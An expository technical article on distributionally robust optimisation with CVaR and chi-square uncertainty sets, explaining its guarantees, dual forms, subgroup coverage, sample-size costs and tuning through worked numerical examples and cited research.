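# Distributionally robust optimisation with CVaR and chi-square uncertainty sets: what it guarantees, what it costs and when it helps

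## Worst-case training and the CVaR and chi-square uncertainty sets

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for making decisions, or training statistical models, when the probability distribution of future data is uncertain. It minimises the loss under the least favourable distribution in a chosen set around the available data, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on those data. DRO was first developed in operations research and finance, for decisions such as how much stock to order or which assets to hold. Machine learning researchers later adopted it as a possible remedy for models that do well on average but badly on particular people or in particular conditions.

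The method's behaviour depends mostly on the uncertainty set. Two of the simplest, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) set and the chi-square ball, reweight the examples without changing them.

### Average loss, and what it can hide

A model with parameters θ makes a prediction for each example, and a loss function ℓ measures how bad the prediction is. The expected loss is the average of ℓ over the distribution P0 from which the training data come. P0 is unknown, so the standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the N training examples, (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i. This gives every example the same weight, 1/N.

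This makes sense if the data the model meets in use also come from P0. If they come from some other distribution Q, this is called distribution shift. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that it can arise when the mix of subpopulations changes or when conditions drift over time in ways nobody modelled. They also point to evidence that accuracy falls even when researchers build a new test set by the same procedure as the old one. A change of mix can also be present already, because the distribution that matters to someone in a badly served group is that group's rather than the whole population's.

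*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) trained an image classifier on 162,770 photographs of celebrities to tell blond hair from dark. Hair colour is correlated with gender in this dataset, and only 1,387 of the training images (0.85 per cent) show blond men. The ERM model classified 94.8 per cent of test images correctly on average, but only 41.1 per cent in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender, which is worse than random guessing. Such a failure has little effect on the average, because a group that makes up 0.85 per cent of the test images can lower average accuracy by at most 0.85 points, even if the model gets every image in it wrong.

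### A minimum over a maximum

DRO replaces the single distribution P0 with an uncertainty set U of distributions near it, and solves

min over θ of max over Q ∈ U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)],

where X is a random example and E_Q the average under Q. ERM is the special case in which U contains P0 and nothing else. In the survey literature the set often has the name "ambiguity set", and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the inner maximum "nature's subproblem".

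One can read the formula as a game between a modeller, who picks θ, and an imaginary adversary, who sees the resulting losses and picks the Q in U that makes the expected loss as large as possible. On a finite training set, Q is a list of non-negative weights q₁, …, q_N that sum to one, so the adversary can only reweight examples, and the expected loss is Σ qᵢℓᵢ(θ). The modeller adjusts θ in reply, which changes the losses, and the adversary may then change the weights. The modeller's gradient is the sum of the per-example gradients, each multiplied by its current weight, so in this sense DRO is ERM on a weighted dataset whose weights change during training.

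The adversary is a device for deriving a bound, not an assumption that the world is hostile. If the data in use follow any distribution Q in the uncertainty set, the expected loss is no larger than the maximum that the modeller has minimised. Duchi and Namkoong compare this with domain adaptation, which reweights the training data to resemble a known target. DRO needs no target, so it is useful when nobody knows in advance where the model will be used. The lack of a target also makes DRO more conservative, because it guards against some distributions that will never occur. The adversary may change the relation between inputs and labels as well as the mix of inputs.

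### Three limits on the adversary

An adversary with no limits would put all the weight on the single worst example, and training would revolve around one image, quite possibly one with the wrong label. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study three objectives, each of which restrains the adversary differently. For a training set of N examples they are:

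- **CVaR at level α:** the largest value of Σ qᵢℓᵢ when no weight may exceed 1/(αN).
- **Chi-square constraint with radius ρ:** the largest value of Σ qᵢℓᵢ when D(q) ≤ ρ, where D(q) = (1/2N) Σ (Nqᵢ − 1)².
- **Chi-square penalty with strength λ:** the largest value of Σ qᵢℓᵢ − λD(q), with no hard limit on D(q).

The likelihood ratio Nqᵢ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the ordinary weight of example i, which is 1/N. For any P0, not only a finite list of examples, the ratio is dQ/dP0 and the same three definitions apply. CVaR caps the ratio at 1/α. The chi-square divergence D(q) is half the mean squared deviation of the ratio from 1, so it is zero when all examples have equal weight and grows as the weights spread apart.

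The factor of one half is a convention that can cause confusion. Kuhn and colleagues omit it, so a ball of radius ρ = 1 in the notation above has radius 2 in theirs.

### Ten losses from 1 to 10

Suppose a model's losses on ten training examples are 1, 2, ..., 10. ERM gives each example a weight of 0.1, so the average loss is 55/10 = 5.5.

CVaR at α = 0.2 caps every weight at 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5. The adversary maximises the weighted loss by giving the largest loss as much weight as the cap allows, then the next largest, until the weights sum to one. Half the weight goes to the loss of 10 and half to the loss of 9, so the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, the average loss over the worst fifth of the data. When αN is not a whole number, the last example to receive weight gets the remainder. At α = 0.25, the cap is 0.4, so the losses of 10, 9 and 8 get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the value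 is 9.2.

Under the chi-square constraint with ρ = 1 the adversary puts weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on losses 7, 8, 9 and 10 and nothing on the rest. The expected loss is

0.1 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 0.7 + 1.6 + 2.7 + 4.0 = 9.0.

To check that these weights lie within the radius, we multiply each by ten to get the likelihood ratios, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4, plus six zeros. Their squared deviations from 1 are 0, 1, 4 and 9, plus six ones. These sum to 20, so the divergence is 20/(2 × 10) = 1, which is exactly the radius. No other weights within the radius give a higher expected loss, because these match the general form of the solution given by Levy and colleagues, in which each weight is proportional to the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold η, and is zero for losses below it. Here η = 6, and the excesses are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

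With the penalty at λ = 1, the best weights are the same and the value is 9.0 − 1 × 1 = 8.0. The penalty also shows why the weights rise in a straight line. Moving a small amount of weight from the loss of 9 to the loss of 10 raises the weighted loss by 1 per unit of weight moved, and raises the penalty term by λN times the current difference between the two weights. These two increases are equal when the difference is 1/(λN) = 0.1, and the same holds between 8 and 9 and between 7 and 8.

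| Loss | Weight under ERM | Weight under CVaR, α = 0.2 | Weight under chi-square, ρ = 1 or λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, each | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value of the objective | 5.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 (constraint), 8.0 (penalty) |

The CVaR profile is flat and the chi-square profile rises. Under CVaR, the losses of 9 and 10 get equal weight because both are in the worst fifth, while the losses of 8 and 1 both get none. A small change in a loss can therefore change its weight abruptly. If the loss of 8 rose to 9.1, it would overtake the loss of 9, and its CVaR weight would jump from 0 to 0.5 while the weight on the loss of 9 fell from 0.5 to 0. Under the chi-square penalty, the same change would raise its weight from 0.2 to about 0.28.

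CVaR gives a higher value than chi-square here (9.5 against 9.0) because of the sizes chosen for the two sets, so the comparison does not show that CVaR is harsher in general. The CVaR weights correspond to likelihood ratios of 5, 5 and eight zeros, which have a divergence of 2 and so lie well outside the chi-square ball of radius 1. With ρ = 2, the chi-square value rises to about 9.58, slightly above CVaR. In general, the chi-square value is at least as high as CVaR when the ball has radius (1/α − 1)/2, because a likelihood ratio that never exceeds 1/α has at most that divergence, and the ball therefore contains the whole CVaR set.

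The two objectives agree at the extremes. CVaR at α = 1 and the chi-square constraint at ρ = 0 both return the average of 5.5. At α = 0.1 or ρ = 4.5, the adversary can put all the weight on the hardest example, and the value is 10. Between these extremes, CVaR gives zero weight to the easiest 1 − α of the data, however close α is to 1, while a small chi-square ball gives every example some weight. At ρ = 0.1, for example, the weights run from about 0.03 on the loss of 1 to about 0.17 on the loss of 10, and the value is about 6.8.

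The settings α and ρ have no units, but λ has the units of the loss, so its effect depends on the loss's scale. If all ten losses double, the CVaR and constraint weights don't change. With the penalty still at λ = 1, however, the adversary concentrates on three examples, with weights of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and λ must also double to restore the original weights. The constrained value is the smallest value, over all λ, of the penalised value plus λρ, which in the example is 8.0 + 1 × 1 = 9.0. Levy and colleagues remark that practitioners rarely know the right ρ beforehand, so it often makes sense to tune λ directly on validation data. Duchi and Namkoong regard a general theory of how to choose the divergence and its radius as an open question. CVaR has the advantage here because α is a share of the population. At α = 0.2, the objective is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation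 that makes up a fifth of the data.

So far we have considered only the inner maximum, for one fixed model. A second model, with a loss of 6 on every example, shows the effect of the outer minimum. It is worse than the original under ERM, with an average loss of 6 against 5.5, but better under all three robust objectives. Reweighting ten equal losses doesn't change their average, so its value is 6 under each objective, against 9.5, 9.0 and 8.0 for the original. Choosing the second model therefore raises the average loss by 0.5 but eliminates the losses of 9 and 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether distributions with more weight on the hard examples ever occur.

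### What reweighting cannot reach

The adversary can make a rare kind of example common, but it cannot introduce an outcome that has probability zero under P0. The CVaR set caps an outcome's probability under Q at 1/α times its probability under P0, so zero stays zero, and the chi-square divergence is infinite for any Q that puts weight where P0 has none. When a training set replaces P0, the restriction is tighter, because the adversary can only reweight the N examples in it. In the hair-colour case, it could count each blond man five times, but it could not add an infrared photograph or a man with green hair if the collection has none.

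*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) objects that chi-square balls leave out too many of the distributions that matter. If the true distribution is continuous, it lies outside the chi-square ball around any finite sample, whatever the radius, because the sample gives probability zero to every value that was not observed. Any guarantee about the true distribution therefore has to come from a statistical argument about how samples behave, not from the ball containing that distribution.

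Divergences also ignore how far apart two examples are. In the ten-loss example, the adversary uses only the ten losses, not the images behind them. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) describes an image-retrieval case in which a ball based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far a reweighting has gone, favours a pathological distribution over the true one because the divergence doesn't account for how similar two shades of colour look.

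Wasserstein sets remove this limitation by letting the adversary move data points, including to places where no training example has ever been. If P0 and Q are two piles of sand, the distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. (This is the simplest version, and others raise the distance to a power.) A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a given distance of P0. Shifting one of ten examples by 2 uses 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 of the allowed distance. Wasserstein sets suit inputs that change slightly, while chi-square and CVaR sets suit changes in the mix. Duchi and Namkoong objected in 2018 that Wasserstein problems have tractable forms only in restrictive cases and remain hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues now report many tractable cases, including a range of linear prediction models for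 which the worst case equals the ordinary loss plus a regularisation term.

Group DRO narrows the adversary's options in another way. The modeller divides the training data into labelled groups beforehand, and the uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of those groups. The expected loss is linear in the mixing proportions, so the worst mixture is always a single group, and the objective becomes the largest of the group averages. If the odd losses of the example form one group and the even losses another, the averages are 5 and 6. The group DRO value is then 6, far below the 9.0 or 9.5 that the adversary reaches when it can pick examples one by one. Sagawa and colleagues chose groups because they thought a general divergence ball can yield overly pessimistic models optimised for implausible distributions, whereas groups let the modeller specify which shifts are realistic. However, somebody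 must know the relevant groups and label every training example with its group. CVaR and chi-square training need no such labels, which explains much of the interest in them.

### Where the objectives came from

Researchers usually trace distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. Scarf looked for the order quantity that does best under the worst demand distribution with a given mean and variance. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which drops probabilities and guards against the worst value in a set of possible values. Operations researchers neglected it until the late 1990s, then developed it rapidly. It was later criticised as too cautious because it treats every value in the set alike, however improbable. DRO addresses this by keeping probabilities and taking the worst case over distributions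 instead.

Economists had reached a similar idea by studying choice. In Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one whose mix they do not know. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989), one of the theories that followed, is part of the intellectual basis for DRO.

CVaR comes from finance. Banks had been using value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small probability. In the ten-loss example, a fifth of the losses exceed 8, so the value at risk at that level is 8. If the largest loss were 100 instead of 10, value at risk would still be 8, but CVaR would rise from 9.5 to 54.5. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) gave a technique that minimises CVaR and calculates value at risk at the same time, often by linear programming, and noted that it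 could also be used outside finance. At about the same time, Artzner and colleagues (1999) and Delbaen (2002) showed that any risk measure with certain sensible properties, which they called coherence, and a mild continuity condition equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. CVaR is one such measure, so people who minimised a portfolio's CVaR were already doing DRO.

Early DRO followed Scarf in fixing a few moments, such as the mean and variance, and admitting every distribution that matched them. Very different distributions can share the same moments, including some that are highly implausible given the data. Kuhn and colleagues credit Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013) and Wang, Glynn and Ye (2016) with instead using a ball around the observed distribution, which the modeller can shrink as data accumulate. Others had already used such balls for particular problems.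 *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) cites Calafiore's 2007 portfolio work, which used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and credits the 2013 paper with showing more generally that robust versions of linear problems stay tractable for most choices of divergence.

The purpose of the radius changed when DRO moved into machine learning. In much of the optimisation literature, the radius accounts for sampling error. The true distribution is fixed and the data only approximate it, so the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the sample size N grows. Duchi and Namkoong instead hold the radius fixed, because they are concerned with a shift in the distribution that more data from the old one would not remove. Machine learning problems are also much larger. Reading every example to find the adversary's weights is practical for a portfolio with a few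 hundred scenarios but burdensome for a million images, and using a small random sample instead biases the gradient. Levy and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the lack of scalable methods had kept DRO out of common machine learning practice, despite its success in operations research.

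## What the worst-case objective guarantees and how much data it needs

### The guarantee and its limits

Write R(θ) for a model's robust loss, meaning its largest expected loss over the uncertainty set U. For every distribution Q in U,

E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)] ≤ R(θ),

and DRO picks the θ that makes the right-hand side smallest. The inequality needs no assumption about the model, the loss or the kind of shift, because it only restates what a maximum is. For the same reason it promises fairly little. A low ceiling on the loss across the whole of U does not imply a lower loss than ERM's under any particular member of U.

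The two models in the ten-loss example show the difference. ERM selects model A, with losses of 1 to 10, and DRO with a chi-square ball of radius 1 selects model B, with a loss of 6 on every example. If the deployment data come only from the easier half of the examples, each with weight 0.2, their distribution has a divergence of 0.5 and lies inside the ball, so the ceilings of 9.0 for A and 6 for B both hold. But A's expected loss on this distribution is 3, lower than B's loss of 6.

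A short argument gives the exact extent of the promise. Call the two solutions θ_E (for ERM) and θ_D (for DRO). For any Q in U,

E_Q[ℓ(θ_D; X)] ≤ R(θ_D) ≤ R(θ_E),

where the last step holds because θ_D minimises R. If Q is the distribution that is worst for the ERM model, then R(θ_E) is the ERM model's own loss under Q, so DRO does at least as well there. Under any other Q the ERM model may win, but by no more than the gap between its worst case and its loss under Q. On unshifted data that gap is 9.0 − 5.5 = 3.5 for model A, while the actual price of choosing B is 0.5. Duchi and Namkoong say openly that the formulation gives no assurance of beating ERM under shifts that are not the worst case, and they leave that question to experiments.

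All this holds for whichever distribution is at the centre of U. In practice that is the training sample, and extending the inequality to reweightings of P0 adds an error term whose size depends on N and on how much protection the modeller asks for.

### Replacing the adversary with a threshold

The inner maximum has one weight per example, yet for both uncertainty sets it reduces to a search for a single number. Pick any threshold η and write (ℓ − η)₊ for the excess of a loss over η, counted as zero when the loss is below η. Replacing ℓ − η by the excess can only increase it, so for any Q

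E_Q[ℓ] ≤ η + E_Q[(ℓ − η)₊].

For CVaR the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/α, so the expected excess under Q is at most 1/α times the expected excess under P0. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the smallest of these bounds equals it:

CVaR at level α = min over η of { η + (1/α) E_P0[(ℓ − η)₊] }.

The bound is exact at the best η because a fraction α of the losses exceed that level, and the adversary puts the full ratio of 1/α on exactly those losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev's technique for portfolios is based on this formula. For the losses 1 to 10 with α = 0.2, the losses 9 and 10 exceed the threshold η = 8 by 1 and 2. The mean excess over all ten examples is 0.3, so the bound is 8 + 0.3/0.2 = 9.5, which matches the direct calculation. A poor threshold gives a valid but looser bound, such as 6 + 1/0.2 = 11 for η = 6.

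For the chi-square ball, write L for the likelihood ratio. L averages 1 under P0, so the divergence, half the mean of (L − 1)², equals half of E[L²] − 1. A radius of ρ therefore means that E[L²] is at most 1 + 2ρ. The expected excess under Q is E_P0[L(ℓ − η)₊], and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most the root mean square of L times the root mean square of the excess. So

chi-square robust loss = min over η of { η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √(E_P0[(ℓ − η)₊²]) }.

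Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality when the ratio is proportional to the excess, so the worst-case weights rise linearly above the threshold. With ρ = 1 and η = 6, the excesses are 1, 2, 3 and 4, their squares sum to 30, and the mean square is 3. The value is 6 + √3 × √3 = 9.0. Thresholds of 5 and 7 give about 9.06 and 9.05.

The penalised version has a similar form. For a fixed λ, its value is the minimum over η of η + λ/2 + E_P0[(ℓ − η)₊²]/(2λ), which is 6 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 8.0 at λ = 1 and η = 6. Adding λρ gives the constrained value of 9.0 only at this λ; the sum is about 9.12 at λ = 0.5 and about 9.27 at λ = 2. The λ that minimises this sum is the root mean square excess divided by √(1 + 2ρ), here √3/√3 = 1, so a penalty of 1 and a radius of 1 give the same weights in this example, though they would not with different losses.

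These dual forms turn the min-max problem into a single minimisation over θ and η, which is convex if the loss is convex in θ. They also show that robustness to shift is equivalent to control of the upper tail of the losses under P0. In the example, cutting the loss of 3 to zero changes neither objective, because 3 is below both thresholds. The chi-square objective squares the excess, which makes it more sensitive than CVaR to extreme losses. It is finite only if the loss has a finite second moment, whereas CVaR requires only a finite mean. The Kullback-Leibler version requires the exponential of the loss to have a finite mean, which is a stronger condition than either.

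### Which subgroups the guarantee covers

CVaR at level α bounds the average loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the population, even if nobody has thought of the subgroup or recorded who belongs to it. This is because shifting the distribution from the population to a subgroup with share β multiplies the frequency of each member by 1/β and that of everyone else by zero, and CVaR allows this if 1/β is at most 1/α. With ten examples and α = 0.2, the bound covers all 45 pairs and every larger set.

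For the chi-square ball, the mean square of the ratio is β × (1/β)² = 1/β, so the divergence is (1/β − 1)/2. This is within the radius ρ if β is at least 1/(1 + 2ρ). A radius of 1 therefore covers every subgroup that makes up at least a third of the data. Covering a subgroup that makes up a tenth requires a radius of 4.5, and covering the blond men in the hair-colour dataset, who make up 0.85 per cent, requires about 58. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) uses the same step from ρ to 1 + 2ρ to limit how far the proportions of a finite set of groups can move.

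Groups smaller than these shares are still partly covered, because the adversary can increase a group's weight without making it the whole population. A group's share can rise from β to β/α under CVaR, and to β + √(2ρβ(1 − β)) under the chi-square constraint. The table compares CVaR at α = 1/3 with a chi-square ball of radius ρ = 1, both of which fully cover any group that makes up at least a third of the population.

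| Group's share under P0 | Largest share under CVaR, α = 1/3 | Largest share under chi-square, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 52% |
| 1% | 3% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.6% |

If losses are never negative and the adversary can raise a group's share to q, the group's average loss is at most the robust loss divided by q. For a group with a share of 10 per cent, this bound is about 1.9 times the robust loss under chi-square and 3.3 times under CVaR. So the chi-square ball protects small groups considerably more for the same nominal coverage. This difference comes from the square root, which also affects how much data is needed, as explained below.

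Duchi and Namkoong say it is challenging to connect the chi-square radius precisely to subgroup size. They cite the Kusuoka representation, which shows that objectives of this kind equal the worst case over mixtures of CVaR values at different levels. In the example, the CVaR values at levels 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are 10, 9.5, 9 and 8.5, and mixing them with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gives the chi-square value of 9.0. A chi-square objective therefore takes several subgroup sizes into account rather than one.

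Covering every subgroup also makes the bound loose for the subgroups that matter. If the two real groups are the odd losses and the even losses, the worse group's average is 6. Each group is half the data, so the corresponding bound is CVaR at α = 0.5, which is 8. This is the average loss of the five hardest examples, which may have nothing else in common.

### Small radii and the variance of the loss

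When the radius is small, the chi-square objective has a simple closed form. Write the likelihood ratio as 1 + u, where u averages zero and has a mean square of at most 2ρ. If m is the mean of the losses and s their standard deviation, the expected loss under Q is m + E[u(ℓ − m)], and Cauchy-Schwarz gives

robust loss ≤ m + √(2ρ) × s = mean + √(2ρ × variance).

Equality requires u to be proportional to ℓ − m, so the weights increase linearly with the loss. This is possible until the weight on the example with the smallest loss, ℓ_min, reaches zero, which happens when √(2ρ)(m − ℓ_min) = s. The losses 1 to 10 have a variance of 8.25, so the formula is exact up to ρ ≈ 0.20. At ρ = 0.1 it correctly gives 5.5 + √1.65 ≈ 6.78. At ρ = 1 it gives 9.56, which is more than 0.5 too high.

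Beyond that point the robust loss behaves better than the formula, whose heavy penalty on the standard deviation can reward a model for doing worse on easy examples. With ρ = 1, raising the smallest loss from 1 to 2 narrows the spread and lowers the formula's value from 9.56 to 9.46, while the robust loss stays at 9.0. The robust loss can never fall when an example's loss rises, because the adversary's weights are never negative.

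Kuhn and colleagues note that most divergences resemble chi-square when the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so small balls of many kinds amount to a variance penalty. CVaR instead puts a hard cap on the likelihood ratio, with no smooth penalty. At α = 0.9 it drops the loss of 1 and averages the other nine, which gives 6.0. The increase over the mean depends on how far the easiest tenth falls below the mean, and the spread of the other losses does not affect it.

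*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) uses DRO and the variance formula to reduce overfitting, without considering distribution shift. Known results bound a model's true average loss by its training average plus a multiple of √(variance/N) plus a term of order 1/N. Minimising that bound directly can be intractable, because the standard deviation of the loss is in general not a convex function of θ, even when the loss is. The chi-square objective with radius ρ/N is convex for convex losses. For bounded losses, it exceeds the training average by at most √(2ρ × variance/N) and at least that amount minus 2Mρ/N, where M is the range of the loss.

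This guarantees that, up to an error of order ρ/N, the resulting model's true average loss is no higher than its robust training loss, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in ρ. Duchi and Namkoong construct a case in which their method's excess loss falls like (log N)/N while ERM's falls like 1/√N. However, they also report that in classical smooth problems, where ERM is already efficient, the robust estimate has a bias of order √(ρ/N).

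None of this protects against a change of distribution. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 5, the radius is 0.0005, and by the share formula the ball covers only subgroups that make up at least 99.9 per cent of the data. A fixed radius of 1 covers subgroups as small as a third of the data, however large N becomes. The two uses differ only in the radius, so it's easy to quote a theorem about one in support of the other. If a small radius improves ordinary test accuracy, that is evidence about overfitting, not about robustness to a change of distribution.

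### When the robust solution differs from the ordinary one

Duchi and Namkoong work out two cases in which the data mix several hidden groups. In the simpler one, each group's observations scatter around its own centre with the same normal noise, the model is a single point θ, and the loss is half the squared distance from θ to the observation. At α = 1, CVaR is the plain average, and the solution is the average of the centres weighted by group size. As α falls towards zero, the solution tends to the minimax point, which minimises the largest distance to any centre. This limit doesn't depend on group sizes, and the method doesn't use group labels.

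Suppose the data form two groups on a line, with 90 per cent around 0, 10 per cent around 10 and a noise variance of 1. ERM gives θ = 1, where the expected loss is 1 for the large group, 41 for the small one and 5 on average. The minimax solution is θ = 5, which lowers the small group's loss to 13 but raises the large group's loss, and so the average, to 13 as well. At a very small α, CVaR averages only the most extreme losses. Normal tails fall off so fast that almost all of these losses come from whichever group is farther from θ, even if that group is rare. Moving θ towards that group therefore lowers the objective until θ is equally far from both groups.

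Their other mixture is a linear regression in which each group, of possibly infinitely many, has its own coefficients, input distribution and noise level. Again the CVaR solution approaches the minimax one as α falls. But the minimax solution can be a poor choice when noise levels differ. Suppose the input has variance 1, the true slopes are 0 and 10, and the noise variances are 1 and 101. A model with slope θ has mean squared errors of θ² + 1 in the first group and (θ − 10)² + 101 in the second. The larger of the two is smallest at θ = 10, so the minimax solution matches the noisy group's true slope and raises the other group's error from an attainable 1 to 101, even though no model can bring the noisy group's error below 101. This happens because the objective compares raw losses, which don't distinguish examples the model fits badly from examples no model could predict.

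Both results concern the limit as α goes to zero and assume the distribution is known exactly. At such small α, a real training set would have hardly any data points in the tail. Duchi and Namkoong describe the examples as stylised.

A robust objective can select the same model as the average loss. Suppose the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the noise is symmetric around zero with a single peak, whatever the inputs. Then, for any threshold, the true coefficients minimise the probability that the squared error exceeds it. They therefore minimise every objective that never falls when losses rise, including the average, CVaR and the chi-square objective at any radius. These objectives also agree when inputs and outcome are jointly normal with mean zero. With finite data, the robust estimate may be less precise than ordinary least squares. DRO can help only if some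 examples must do worse for others to do better, as happens when one simple model has to fit groups in which the inputs relate differently to the outcome.

### Why heavier protection needs more data

A training set is only a sample of the losses, and it represents the upper tail worst. This matters more when the adversary can give rare events much more weight. Duchi and Namkoong study a family of divergences in which the penalty on a large likelihood ratio t grows like t^k. Chi-square is the case k = 2. A smaller k penalises large ratios less, so the ball is larger and the protection is stronger. The dual form raises the excess to the power k* = k/(k − 1), which is 2 for chi-square. As k tends to infinity, k* tends to 1, as in CVaR.

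For bounded losses and k between 1 and infinity, the trained model's robust loss is provably within order N^(−1/2) log N of the best possible if k is at least 2, and within order N^(−1/k*) log N if k is smaller. Matching lower bounds show that, up to logarithmic factors, no other method using the same data can achieve a faster rate across all distributions.

| Exponent k | Error shrinks in proportion to (logarithms aside) | Data needed to halve the error |
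|---|---|---|
| 2 (chi-square) or more | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | N^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |

Chi-square therefore sits at the boundary. It is the heaviest protection in the family that keeps the usual square-root rate.

The slower rates come from events that the sample misses. Suppose the loss is M with probability β and zero otherwise. With exponent k, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad event from β to roughly a constant times β^(1/k*). If β = 1/N, about 37 per cent of samples of size N do not contain the event, and every objective computed from those samples is zero. With N = 10,000, that zero is wrong by 0.0001M for the ordinary average, 0.0003M for CVaR at α = 1/3, about 0.014M for the chi-square objective at ρ = 1, and about 0.040M for the objective with k = 1.5 at the same radius. The lower-bound proofs use two-valued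 losses of this kind.

Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, extends this picture to divergences in general. What counts is the growth of the divergence function φ(t) relative to t. To estimate the robust loss of a single fixed model to accuracy ε, when losses lie between −B and B, any method needs at least the order of

B²/ε² + (B/ε) × g⁻¹(ρB/ε)

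samples, where g(t) = φ(t)/t. For chi-square, g grows in proportion to t, so both terms are of order B²/ε² and a larger radius raises the requirement in proportion. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, g grows only like log t, so the requirement is exponential in ρB/ε. If φ(t)/t does not grow without limit, as with total variation or the Hellinger distance, no number of samples suffices for every distribution. The adversary can then give a fixed amount of weight to an outcome however improbable it is, and a sample of moderate size will usually contain no trace of it. Li shows that upper and lower bounds match for CVaR and for the chi-square divergence used here, among others.

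Using CVaR reduces the effective sample size. Levy and colleagues compare the CVaR of a random sample of n losses with that of the population. On average the sample value is too low, because CVaR's threshold is chosen to minimise the value on that sample, and the shortfall is at most of order B/√(αn). An ordinary average has an error of order B/√n, so an estimate of CVaR at level α from n examples is about as accurate as an average of αn examples. If α is the share of blond men in the hair-colour dataset, the 162,770 examples are equivalent to 1,387, and the error is roughly eleven times that of an ordinary average over the full dataset. The corresponding bound for chi-square is of order B√((1 + ρ)(log n)/n). When ρ is large enough to cover subgroups of a small share α, 1 + ρ is about half of 1/α, so the reduction in effective sample size is similar.

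These rates describe the least favourable distribution for each N. For one fixed, well-behaved distribution, Duchi and Namkoong show that the estimated parameters converge to their limit at the usual √N rate with asymptotically normal errors, so ordinary confidence intervals apply. The conditions include a unique, smooth optimum and, for chi-square, a finite fourth moment of the loss.

The explicit finite-sample bounds are too loose to be of much numerical use. With one parameter, a million examples and ρ = 1, the bound on the excess robust loss at 90 per cent confidence is about 2.6 times the largest possible loss. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is uninformative for a network with more parameters than examples. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how the bound should depend on dimension. The theorems are much more useful for understanding how the amount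 of data needed changes with k, α and ρ than for judging whether a given dataset is large enough.

### Choosing α or ρ

If the modeller knows the smallest subgroup share that matters, they can set α to that share, or ρ to (1/α − 1)/2, and check that αN examples are enough to learn from. More often the share is unknown. The standard way to choose an unknown setting is to hold out a random part of the training data and keep the setting with the lowest average loss there. This defeats the purpose of DRO, because a random hold-out set follows P0, and minimising average loss under P0 is the goal of ERM. The procedure will therefore tend to select a radius near zero.

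Duchi and Namkoong propose choosing k and ρ using validation data that deliberately differ from the training data. Without further information, they sort the examples by outcome and divide them into five equal groups. They hold out a fifth of each group, train on the rest, and score each setting of k and ρ by its highest loss on any of the five held-out parts. This assumes that variation already in the data is a good proxy for future shifts, which is plausible if the hard cases cluster at high or low outcomes but fails if they are spread evenly across outcomes.

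Their other heuristic is to tune directly on a small extra dataset from some worse-than-average subgroup, when one is available. In their simulations, this worked even with 100 observations from a group far from the one they wanted to protect. Neither heuristic provides a guarantee beyond the one for the selected ball. Tuning on a known weak group also gives up part of the advantage of training without group labels, as does using group labels for tuning in benchmarks.

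Few theoretical results help with this trade-off. Most bounds for DRO either let the radius shrink with N or measure success by the worst-case loss, so a larger radius only makes the bound worse. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the excess loss under the target distribution, where the model is deployed. Its analysis covers Wasserstein balls, not CVaR or chi-square sets. Two terms of the bound depend on the radius. One is proportional to the distance between the target distribution and the nearest member of the ball, and falls to zero once the ball contains the target. The other is the gap between average and worst-case loss for the model that is best on the original distribution, and it grows with the radius.

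A better bound doesn't necessarily mean a better model. In the paper's illustration, the loss is |1 − xz|, the model parameter x lies between 0 and 1, and all the original data have z = 1. ERM gives x = 1, and so does DRO for every radius below 1, so their losses are identical whatever value z shifts to. Yet the DRO bound in this example is never lower than the ERM bound, and it's higher for shifts smaller than the radius.

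They compare DRO with robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable loss instead of a radius and looks for the model whose expected loss exceeds that level by the least per unit of distance from the training data. In the illustration, an acceptable loss of 0.6 leads to x = 0.4. If z moves from 1 to 3, the loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for ERM and DRO. If z stays at 1, the loss is 0.6, compared with 0 for ERM and DRO.

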